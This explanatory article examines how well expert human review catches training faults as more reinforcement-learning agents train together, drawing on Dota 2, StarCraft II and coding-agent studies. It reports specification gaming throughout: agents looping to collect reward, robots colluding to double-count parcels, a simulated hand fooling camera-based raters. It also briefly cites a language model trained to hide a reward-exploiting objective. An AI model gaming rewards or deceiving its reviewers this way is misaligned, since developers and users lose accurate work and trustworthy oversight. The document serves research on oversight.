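# How Far Expert Review of Agent Behavior Can Catch Training Bugs as the Number of Agents Grows

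## Training agents together, and the faults a reviewer looks for

In expert review of agent behavior, people who know the task watch an AI system during training, or read a record of what it did, and report whatever looks wrong. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a player in a video game (OpenAI Five in Dota 2, GT Sophy in the racing game Gran Turismo), or a language model that writes and runs code. Review becomes harder when developers train several agents together, because some faults lie in how the agents affect one another, and an expert who watches each agent in turn can miss them.

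### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. It chooses its actions using a learned rule called a policy, and a reward function, usually a formula that the developers write, scores what it does. One complete run of the task, such as a match, a race or a warehouse shift, is called an episode. The policy often starts out random. After each batch of episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward function is the only description of the task that the algorithm uses, so an error in the function changes the task the agent is trained to do.

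If a chess program receives a reward only for winning, such as +1 per win, that reward does not directly show which moves contributed to the win. Developers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but each added reward is another place where they can make a mistake.

### What changes when several agents learn at once

When two agents learn in the same environment, what happens next depends on both agents' actions, and each agent's policy keeps changing. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B does best by always playing paper. Once A adjusts, paper is no longer B's best choice, even though the rules haven't changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. The number of joint actions also grows quickly as agents are added.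 If each agent has ten possible actions, two agents have a hundred joint actions and six have a million.

A reviewer's approval of a policy therefore becomes outdated as the other agents change. An expert who finds nothing wrong with a policy in March has judged it alongside the teammates and opponents it had at that time.

How agents treat one another depends largely on how their rewards relate. Agents in a cooperative setting share one goal, while in a competitive setting one side gains what the other loses. Mixed settings combine the two, as when drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Developers can give each agent an individual reward for its own results, or give all of them a team reward for the group's results.

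Many developers train agents by self-play, in which agents play against or alongside current or past copies of themselves. OpenAI (2018) had its Dota 2 agents play 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against earlier versions to keep them from collapsing into a single strategy. Self-play saves developers the work of supplying opponents, but it also means that the players share the same blind spots. If no copy ever punishes a bad habit, training is unlikely to remove it, though a person who has played the game for years may notice it immediately.

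### Two robots in a warehouse

For example, two warehouse robots might each earn one point per delivery. The developers want every parcel to reach the packing station that ordered it, but their formula adds a point whenever any station's scanner registers a parcel.

Suppose the formula does not check which station a parcel is delivered to. Both robots learn to carry everything to the nearest one. This is a reward bug, an error or gap in the reward function that makes it reward something the designers did not want or punish something they did want. The bug was there before either robot moved. Bugs that punish good behavior are harder to notice. If a collision costs both robots a point, including one that stood still while the other ran into it, the robots may learn to avoid the narrow aisles where half the parcels wait. The warehouse then runs slower than it should, but no score looks suspicious.

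Now suppose the developers have corrected the formula, but the simulator in which the robots train has a flaw. Its scanner counts a parcel each time the parcel crosses a line on the floor, so a robot that rolls back and forth over the line collects a point per crossing. This behavior is an exploit, meaning it scores well by using a loophole in the reward, the rules or the simulator. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe real exploits of both reward bugs and simulator faults. In a boat-racing game, developers added points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent exploited this reward by circling and hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. In a walking task, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a fault in the simulator's physics allowed. Checking the reward formula would not have revealed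 that fault. A reward bug can also exist for a long time before any agent learns to exploit it.

Suppose, finally, that the developers make the scanner ignore a parcel if the same robot delivered it last. One robot can no longer gain by repeating a delivery, but two robots can. Robot A delivers the parcel, robot B picks it up, carries it around the corner and delivers it again, and then A does the same. This is collusion, which means coordination between agents that benefits them against the interests of the designer or of others the system should serve. The robots don't need to communicate or plan this, because training strengthens the pattern if both receive more reward whenever they happen to fall into it. An expert who follows either robot sees it collect and deliver parcels, and would have to follow the parcel to notice the loop.

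So a reviewer may find the reward bug by reading the formula carefully, and the exploit by watching one robot carefully, but can miss collusion with both methods. Developers can sometimes prevent collusion by changing the reward. OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each Dota 2 agent's reward, to keep the two teams from finding situations in which both gained. The same subtraction would end the parcel loop, since B would lose a point for every point A gained. But it would also give A a reason to block B's path, so it is a poor remedy for agents that are supposed to work together.

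### Who earned the team's reward

A robot with an individual reward gains nothing by clearing an aisle for another robot. A team reward gives it a reason to help, but also creates the credit problem. An idle agent receives as much reward as a working one, and the learning algorithm cannot easily distinguish them. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources for a shared score. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. Both receive +1, so training makes A more likely to walk away next time.

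The effect has been known for years in game-like tasks. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, named it the "lazy agent" problem and attributed it to each agent seeing only part of the situation. An idle agent may also stay idle because its clumsy first attempts can hinder a competent teammate and lower the score for both. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reported something similar in a language-model system where one agent plans how to approach a problem and another carries out the reasoning. It measured how much each agent's steps influenced what followed. After joint training, the reasoning agent contributed substantially less than the planner, and the imbalance was more pronounced than in the untrained pair.

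One common compromise blends the two kinds of reward:

reward = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called "team spirit". Say robot A makes ten deliveries in an episode and robot B makes none, so the team average is five. The robots receive 10 and 0 with t = 0, 7.5 and 2.5 with t = 0.5, and 5 each with t = 1. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains why t changes during training. A low value early on gives each agent a clearer signal about its own skills, but the developers ultimately want every agent to act for the team, which corresponds to t = 1.

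In a team of n agents, one more delivery raises the reward of the agent that made it by (1 − t) + t/n points, so for any t above 0 the increase shrinks as the team grows. At t = 1, it is half a point with two agents and a thousandth of a point with a thousand, while the deliveries of the other 999 agents also change the average.

Idleness is not always a fault. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. A team earned a reward if at least one member reached the right answer, minus up to a quarter for the total text its members generated. When the researchers instead rewarded each agent for its own success, the agents faced a social dilemma that undermined cooperation. Under the team reward, a member that writes nothing adds nothing to the penalty and still receives the full reward. In one of the two tasks,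 each agent held a private number that the team needed, so one silent member made the whole team fail. In the other, a search through a maze of rooms, any agent could find the exit alone, so a team could succeed with idle members.

In the maze, an idle agent is harder to detect from the success rate when the team is larger. If each agent searched independently and succeeded 30% of the time, four agents would find the exit in 76% of attempts and three in 66%, a gap that developers could notice. Sixteen agents would succeed in 99.7% of attempts and fifteen in 99.5%, so developers could tell almost nothing from the success rate about whether one of the sixteen was doing any work.

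### When the agents are language models

A reviewer of game agents mostly watches replays, while a reviewer of language-model agents can read a log of the team's messages, reasoning, tool calls and actions. The log shows what an agent wrote before it acted, but a reviewer should not treat those words as neutral commentary, because they are as much a product of the reward as the actions are. Jha and colleagues, for example, applied the team's score to every piece of text an agent generated, including its messages.

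The logs are also long and vary in structure. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists several differences between these teams and the older game setting. Agents communicate in free-form language, take on different roles such as planner or critic, and work in parallel for hours, and a coordinating agent may create new ones partway through an episode. Most academic experiments that Zhang surveyed ran for 10 to 100 steps. The Chinese company Moonshot reported up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.5 system, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version. Zhang also argues, qualitatively and without giving a rate, that when every step gets an equal share of one final reward, the contribution of any single step becomes harder to identify as the log gets longer.

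A reviewer needs to know whether the agents trained together or only work together. Moonshot has disclosed that it trained Kimi K2.5's coordinating agent by reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, Zhang found public accounts of agents working in parallel but no disclosure of whether they were trained to coordinate. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a similar arrangement, in which named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check the results. If agents never trained together, a bad habit in how they work together cannot have come from a shared reward, and the developers should look first at the instructions, the tools and each model's separate training. If they did train together, the reward may have strengthened the habit, and new instructions may hide it without removing it. Joint training is no longer confined to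 large laboratories. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) walks readers through an example that costs roughly $50.

### Why developers ask people to watch

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to classify what goes wrong between agents, and wrote that such failures were "already occurring, largely unnoticed". He distinguished five classes:

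- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- Adversarial optimization: one agent takes advantage of gaps in another's picture of the system.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent feeds another false evidence, or hides true evidence from it.
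- Goal co-option: one agent controls the machinery that another runs on or relies on.

In his clearest example, two pricing programs on Amazon, each following a simple rule, together drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Manheim supports his claim of "largely unnoticed" faults with examples rather than a count, and somebody did notice the book's price. His list also mostly concerns two parties, and it leaves out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system, so it doesn't cover the parcel loop. Still, the claim is plausible because the tool developers consult most often cannot detect many of these faults.

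That instrument is the reward curve, a plot of average reward per episode over training. It shows whether the agents are getting better at what the formula measures. When a warehouse robot discovers the double-counting scanner, the curve rises just as it would if the robot had found a faster route, so the curve cannot reveal the fault in the formula. Winning against strong opponents doesn't rule out bugs either. OpenAI reported that its Dota 2 agents could defeat good human players while the code still contained serious bugs.

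Reading the reward formula has limited use for finding faults. The Dota 2 reward had some twenty items, and one deliberately subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy hero because a kill already brought large rewards in gold and experience. A reviewer could mistake that for a sign error. Some of the worst gaps are things the formula leaves out, so reading it won't reveal them. Krakovna and colleagues attribute many false assumptions to "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Expert reviewers can use their knowledge of the task to judge what the agents do. A warehouse supervisor who sees a parcel go around twice knows that something is wrong without having read the formula.

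Experts can be fooled too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained to grasp an object, with rewards based on the judgments of people watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Training pushes agents toward whatever earns the reward, and here the reward depended on how the grasp looked. Agents are under less of this pressure when reviewers' verdicts never enter the reward, though some of it returns if developers run training many times and keep the version the reviewers liked best.

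## Setting up an expert review, and how many faults reviewers find

Anyone running an expert review has to choose the reviewers, what to show them and what procedure they should follow. Researchers have studied all three choices, mostly with one or two agents, and their results suggest that a single reviewer will usually miss most of the faults. In the experiment closest to this kind of review, experienced strategy-game players found about 8% of the known faults when they worked in their own way and 23% when they followed a structured procedure.

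### Who reviews

Domain experts know what good work on the task looks like, and engineers know how the agent works and what its records contain. Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a seeded fault, which the researchers had planted to measure how many people would find it. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. The rate was 17% for self-described beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

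Engineers without domain knowledge can still contribute by writing rules. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList, a software-testing method, to an agent that plays a custom StarCraft II game. In the game, two AI players buy buildings that produce troops in a top and a bottom lane, and each tries to destroy one of the other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts how the game would look after each promising option and how likely it would be to win from there. A CheckList rule describes something the predictions should never contain, such as a base regaining health, which the game does not allow. A computer searches all the predictions for violations.

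Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but had never seen the game, tried the method in two-hour sessions that began with a 30-minute tutorial. They wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 sound and 12 reasonable grounds for suspicion. The other 16 rested on a wrong assumption about the game. One student wrote 41 usable rules, mostly checking the permitted range of a few quantities, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten of the fifteen kinds of violation that the researchers identified.

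The agent's developers also applied their own rules to one game it had lost. Of 103,520 predictions, 26,540 broke a single rule, that the enemy's top base cannot regain health. Yet the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents, and nobody watching a replay would have seen the faulty predictions, because they exist only inside the agent's planning. Lam and colleagues had no complete list of the agent's faults, so their study doesn't show what share the rules caught.

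Their method only works with agents that plan in terms people can read, and many do not. The same idea should also work on a record of events, though. For example, a rule that no parcel may earn more than one point would expose the two-robot delivery loop. A supervisor is well placed to think of that rule, and an engineer to write it. Neither study tested mixed teams, so it is only a reasonable guess that pairing the two works better than using either alone. The person who wrote the reward function should not be the only reviewer, since they may miss the same things when watching the agents that they missed when writing it.

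### What the reviewers see

A replay is the simplest material to give reviewers, but people infer more from one than it shows. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of simulated agents learning to navigate a space or push an object, and collected 832 statements of what they thought about the agents' goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning. In a longer account of the study, Hilpert and colleagues give the example of an observer inferring that an agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

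A reviewer could make the same mistake with the warehouse robots that avoid narrow aisles. The reviewer may approve because the robots look careful, when in fact they avoid the aisles because they are penalized for being hit. One precaution is to have reviewers write down what the agents seem to be trying to achieve before they see the reward formula. Any goal that appears only in their notes or only in the formula deserves a closer look. Hilpert and colleagues did not ask anyone to find faults, so their study doesn't show how often such a misreading hides a fault.

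The format of the video mattered in the first experiment. Of the nine participants, those who watched the training in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in full. However, the sample is small, and more statements don't necessarily mean more faults found. Short clips can also cut off interactions between agents, since a clip may end before the second robot picks up the parcel that the first one delivered. Pausing a continuous replay is safer than cutting it into clips.

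The viewpoint also affects what reviewers notice. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object succeeded because people watched it from a single angle. A camera that always follows one of several agents has a similar weakness, so reviewers should have at least one view that follows something the agents share, such as a parcel, a ball or a file.

Reviewers can also see an explanation of what the agent did. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the answers of an agent that looks up information on the web were right, using one of three displays. When the answer was wrong, they recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to evidence,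 and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gaps may partly reflect easier tasks. But the participants' reasons also suggest that the display mattered, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

The researchers then linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's actions and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Developers who choose a review tool by how confident reviewers say it makes them could therefore choose one that makes reviewers' mistakes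 harder to notice.

### What a procedure adds

The US Army developed After-Action Review as a way for soldiers to discuss what happened in an exercise and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for AI agents, called After-Action Review for AI or AAR/AI. A facilitator leads one or more reviewers through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the domain and its rules.
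2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer identifies what did happen.
5. The reviewer describes why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer writes down what they learned from all of them together.

The experiment used the same StarCraft II game as the CheckList study. The 65 participants had at least ten hours of experience with real-time strategy games and had never taken a course in AI. A coin flip assigned 33 of them to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes and being told to look for "problems" in the loser's play, everyone watched a replay of one AI player losing to another.

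The replay paused at two decision points, which the researchers had chosen because each contained five known faults. Everyone predicted what the agent would do, watched what it did and described it. They then opened a diagram of the agent's predictions, where they could click on anything that looked wrong. At both stages, the AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought the agent had acted or reasoned as it did and what they would change. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. The other group saw the same diagram but moved around it as they liked.

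A person could earn up to one point for locating a fault and one for describing it. Recall is the share of available points the person earned, and precision compares those points with the number of reports that person submitted.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

A reviewer using AAR/AI thus found the equivalent of 2.3 of the ten faults, roughly three times the 0.8 found by a reviewer without it. The procedure helped with all ten faults. Khanna and colleagues describe AAR/AI users as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

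The group that submitted more reports had a smaller share of bad ones, which is the opposite of what often happens. Precision was still low in both groups, partly because repeat reports of the same fault counted toward the total but earned no credit. A developer would have had to read about 13 reports from each AAR/AI user to learn of two or three faults.

The experiment does not show which part of the procedure helped. AAR/AI users spent more time on both decision points, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. People who named problems after a concept from the game, arithmetic or AI, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to score higher (correlations between 0.45 and 0.54), while people who used labels like "problem2" tended to score slightly lower. Descriptive labels may have helped, but better reviewers may also be more likely to write them.

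### What carries over to training bugs

All ten faults were in the agent's predictions, and none were in its reward function. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units called immortals, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round. Anyone who knows the rules can show that this is wrong. Reward bugs are often harder to establish, because the behavior they produce may break no rule. A robot that carries every parcel to the nearest station does nothing the simulator forbids, so a reviewer must know where the parcels were supposed to go to recognize the fault.

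Reviewers also had several advantages that they would not have in practice. The researchers exaggerated nine of the ten faults, after people in a pilot study rarely found some of them at their natural size. The one fault they left alone was a mismatch among three predictions that should have been the same, where one had one soldier too few. None of the 32 people working without AAR/AI found it. The researchers also picked the decisions to examine and cut the diagram down to a part that contained all the faults. But the sessions lasted only two hours, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short, so reviewers with more time might find more.

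Only two agents played, as opponents, and every fault was in the predictions of one of them. This is the study's most important limit for teams of agents. Reviewers never had to notice collusion, or an idle agent that shared a reward with busy ones, so the recall figures don't directly measure how well reviewers find faults that arise between agents. Research on human oversight is also thin in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of it as conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

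A team running a different review can reasonably apply the finding that structured questions help and expect one reviewer to miss a lot, but using 0.233 as its estimate of recall would be a mistake. If the team needs its own figure, it can plant faults and count how many its reviewers report.

Adding reviewers helps less when some faults are much harder to find than others. If every fault were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, five people who each found 23% of the faults would together find about 73%. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 75% of the people who encountered one seeded fault fixed it, but only 8% of those who encountered another did. At those rates, at least one of five people working separately would almost certainly fix the easier fault, but there would be only a 34% chance that any of them fixed the harder one. Another reviewer with the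 same background mostly finds the easy faults again, so it is probably better to add someone with different knowledge or give the new reviewer a different view.

### Why reviewers miss what is in front of them

Most people who missed a fault in the coding study had done something beyond the required automatic check. People did so in 65 of 71 cases. In 23 of those cases, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, people looked at a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. People recognized the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults by other routes.

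In one task, the agent had written code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example, would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A reviewer of trained agents can likewise write down what could go wrong and then find an episode in which it would show. To check whether the warehouse robots distinguish between stations when delivering a parcel, the reviewer needs an episode in which the right station is far away.

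Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although some of that difference must be time spent on the repair itself.

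Participants fixed 28% of faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is still a good reason to tell reviewers which of their reports were right and which faults they missed. An obvious failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the effect could be much smaller than it looks.

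People have done better when they worked in teams and looked for one particular kind of fault. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which researchers trained a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting its reward. Three of four teams discovered the objective using auditing tools, without being told what it was. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one model with one planted objective, and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

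People can also largely agree on whether a particular record shows an agent exploiting its reward. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently labeled records of coding agents. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82. They rejected more of the examples in subjective categories, such as needlessly complex code. High agreement means that reviewers apply similar standards, but all three could still have missed the same exploit.

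### A review form

In a real review, the reviewer has to choose which decisions to examine. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) extends AAR/AI to cover this choice. The reviewer starts with charts of the whole episode, picks out moments that look odd, and then examines individual decisions and the agent's predictions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a reviewer sees that one base began losing health at decision 13 and traces the trouble back to a buildup of enemy troops at decision 11. She predicts that the agent will defend that lane next, but it buys troops for the other lane.

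The form below follows the same order. Before the session, the facilitator should fill in the task's rules, what the designers want, and the version of every agent's policy, because a verdict may not hold if any of these changes. Each reviewer should then complete the form alone, before seeing other people's reports or any automatic warnings. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer who checked 90 records of agent behavior could see the labels a program had already assigned. For 67 of the records, the reviewer confirmed all of the record's labels in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favors agreement.

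| Step | What the reviewer does | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Pause before the decision. Write what each agent should do next, and what it probably will do. | "Robot B should fetch a new parcel from the shelves, and probably will." |
| Watch | Play the scene once following each agent, and once following something they share. | "Followed robot A, robot B and parcel 12." |
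| Describe | Write what happened, and whether anything was good, bad or interesting. Leave out reasons. | "B picked up parcel 12, which A had just delivered, and delivered it again." |
| Explain | Suggest a cause and a way to check it. Then open the logs, the agent's predictions or the reward record. | "Both robots may earn a point for the same parcel. Check the points for parcel 12." |
| Label | Name the problem in the language of the task. Mark it definite or possible, and suggest a change. | "Same parcel delivered twice. Definite. Pay once per parcel." |

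Both groups in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much that step contributes. It is included because a strange action can seem sensible once the reviewer has seen it, and a written prediction records what they expected beforehand. Reviewers should also fill in the form when nothing looks wrong, and list what they checked so that the next reviewer can look elsewhere. When a reviewer labels a specific problem, an engineer can turn the label into a rule and search every recorded episode for other cases.

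## What watching caught and missed in Dota 2 and Gran Turismo

Experiments with known faults can measure the share that reviewers find. Real training projects have no complete list of faults, so the evidence comes from developers' own accounts of what went wrong, who noticed it and how late. OpenAI has published accounts of its agents for the battle game Dota 2, and Sony AI of GT Sophy, which races cars in Gran Turismo. The companies chose which faults to describe, and faults that nobody found are missing, so the accounts can't be used to calculate recall. They do show which kinds of fault experts noticed, often while playing against the agents rather than reviewing recordings.

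### Dota 2, one against one

Dota 2 is normally played by two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, while computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes toward the enemy's base. In 2017 OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version and trained a bot for it mainly by self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes fast progress. In May, a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players was improving faster than the bot. On August 7, the bot won matches against two professionals and a former professional.

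One of them, Pajkatt, still won a game against the bot. He bought a magic wand, which stores charges and turns them into healing, unusually early. He then lured the bot into a fight and healed himself during it. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand because the developers had restricted the bots to a few dozen approved sets of items, none of which included one. After the match, they added a set with an early wand.

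Watching more self-play games would not have revealed this fault in the training setup, because the situation never came up in them. A Dota expert might have found it earlier by checking the list of approved items for omissions.

On Wednesday, about three hours before a match against another professional, Arteezy, the developers tested the newest version of the bot and saw it lose a lot of health during the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an earlier version, but then noticed that the rest of its play was excellent and that its early weakness baited other bots into attacking too aggressively. As a stopgap, they let Monday's version play the first wave and the new version play the rest. They finished 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived, and the bot beat him 10–0. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait, which removed the problem. A reviewer who had watched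 only the first minute would have described the behavior correctly, but the obvious conclusion, that the new version was worse, would have led the team to discard its strongest version.

The next day Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, lost all six of his games to the bot. He pointed out that it had learned to cast razes, which are short-range bursts of damage, from where its opponent could not see it. The developers had not known why this would help. A magic wand gains a healing charge when an enemy uses an ability nearby, but only if the enemy is visible, so the bot was denying its opponent healing. Sumail had noticed a useful tactic that the developers could easily have taken for a quirk or a mistake.

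Sumail also called the bot unbeatable. At the same tournament, OpenAI invited players to beat it by any means they liked, and over more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of weakness:

- Creep pulling: a player repeatedly gets newly arrived creeps to chase them. Eventually dozens of creeps are following the player around the map, and the bot's tower falls through attrition.
- A speed advantage: two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, make a player's hero much faster than the bot at the start. The player uses this to get a quick first kill and then needs only one more.
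- Early razes: several very skilled players killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

Six games are a small sample, even with an excellent player. If one game in a hundred includes a tactic that beats the bot, there is a 94% chance that six games won't include it, but almost no chance that a thousand won't. Unlike a professional in a match, the public players could also lose as often as they liked while they looked for something that worked.

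OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses as it had fixed the early wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. It did not expect this to work for the full game, where strange situations would be common and nobody could list them all. It had already used a more general fix when a test player kept beating the one-against-one bot. OpenAI increased the random variation in properties such as heroes' health and speed during training, and the test player started to lose. An expert can prompt this kind of fix by winning repeatedly, without explaining exactly what is wrong.

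### What observers saw in OpenAI Five

In 2018 OpenAI moved on to the five-against-five game with OpenAI Five, in which copies of one policy control all the heroes on a team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the developers noticed all five heroes staying together in a single lane and fighting anyone who approached. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team lost the gold and experience available in the other lanes. The developers responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes during training and penalizing a hero for every second it spent in the wrong one. They had described the behavior accurately, but in a later experiment the lane assignments brought little benefit, so the fix may have added an unnecessary term to the reward formula.

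OpenAI (2018) described another visible fault after a public match that August. Players place wards, items that reveal part of the map, to watch for enemies. The agents often dropped them seemingly in whatever direction they were heading. The developers suspected the design of the neural network. A single component chose both where to move and where to place a ward, and they thought training had mostly adapted it to movement. So they copied the component and let one copy learn movement and the other ward placement. A Dota player could have recognized that the wards were in bad places, but suggesting this cause required knowledge of the network.

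The developers also saw heroes walk out of areas where shrapnel was raining down but not avoid entering them. According to OpenAI, the agents had no information at the time about shrapnel zones, which human players see on screen. The agents could only tell that their health was falling. Reviewers can look for this pattern in other tasks, because an agent that reacts to harm but never anticipates it may be missing an input.

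Spectators noticed a problem with the rules of the environment. In the August match, each hero had its own courier, a unit that delivers items, and opponents could not kill it. In the ordinary game, a whole team shares one courier that opponents can kill. The extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack constantly when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) acknowledges that many observers felt this was not real Dota, and the developers switched to a single courier less than two weeks after the match. The developers had known about the extra couriers all along, but observers contributed a judgment about how much they changed the game.

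### The penalty for reaching level 25

In a June 2018 post, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams and had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile of players. OpenAI also disclosed that the code that had defeated amateurs contained a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25. A hero's level rises with experience, and 25 was then the highest level, so the bug punished agents for something that players normally want.

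OpenAI does not say how it found the bug, so we can't count it as a success for expert review or as proof that review could not have found it. But even attentive experts could have missed it, for several reasons.

One explanation is that the penalty would rarely have applied in the games people watched. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists four games from an internal event on June 6, 2018, which lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. Heroes usually need longer than that to reach the highest level. Strong teams win quickly, so the better the agents played, the less chance observers had to see the late stages of a long game.

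Agents could also have learned to avoid the penalty in ways that looked normal. A hero close to level 25 might collect less experience, or the team might try to finish the game sooner. Both are ordinary decisions in Dota, and a quick finish looks like skill. OpenAI Five did play fast, aggressive games. OpenAI attributed that style to the extra couriers, so a reviewer who thought the agents were in a hurry would have had a good explanation unrelated to the reward. Nobody has shown that the level-25 penalty contributed to the style.

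The opponents would not have exposed the bug either. In self-play, both teams learned from the same faulty formula, so neither was likely to discover how much the other lost by holding back. Human teams had not learned from that formula, but many of them lost before this difference could affect the game.

Finally, experts had never seen how well the agents would have played without the level-25 penalty bug. OpenAI compared a training run on the old code with one after it had fixed several bugs. But it had also fixed others, such as rare crashes during training, so the comparison can't show how much harm the penalty did.

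The forum user jsevillamol drew a more reassuring lesson in *jsevillamol's shortform*, noting that people often expect training to amplify small errors in a goal, yet OpenAI Five performed well with "a seriously buggy reward function". jsevillamol calls this "hardly conclusive" and suggests distorting reward functions on purpose to see when behavior breaks down. That experiment would be more informative, because the Dota 2 bug is a weak test of how much error training can tolerate. The penalty seldom applied, and the formula had many correct items that rewarded progress toward winning.

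A record of each hero's reward, broken down by component, would have shown a sudden drop at level 25 in any game that lasted long enough. A reviewer could have noticed it without knowing anything about Dota strategy.

### Faults that the developers found in other ways

At least two other faults in OpenAI Five were found without an expert noticing strange play. The developers trained a second agent in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that they saw its average reward and TrueSkill rating fall when it began using an item called Divine Rapier. They calculated the rating from games against older agents of known strength. When they repeated the training without the item, the rating kept improving. A hero who dies drops the rapier, and anyone can pick it up, including an enemy. The developers suspected that the rapier made rewards less predictable and therefore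 harder to learn from. They updated the rating about every two hours, so it could reveal a decline long before a scheduled match against experts would.

The other fault was in 128 of the network's learned numbers, which were left over from an abandoned experiment with the "team spirit" setting. A developer investigating a failed change to the network found that replacing these numbers with zeros made the agent stronger. The new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. The developers believed training had not corrected the numbers because replacing them with zeros raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same. Nobody could have seen this fault by watching, because no single game would have contained an obvious mistake, and it takes several hundred games to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even one with reasonable confidence.

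Another fault, whose discovery is undocumented, appears in the paper's list of changes for August 18, 2018 as the removal of "cheating" observations. The developers use "cheating" elsewhere for information that a human player could not see. If the agents had been using such information, spectators might have mistaken it for skilled anticipation.

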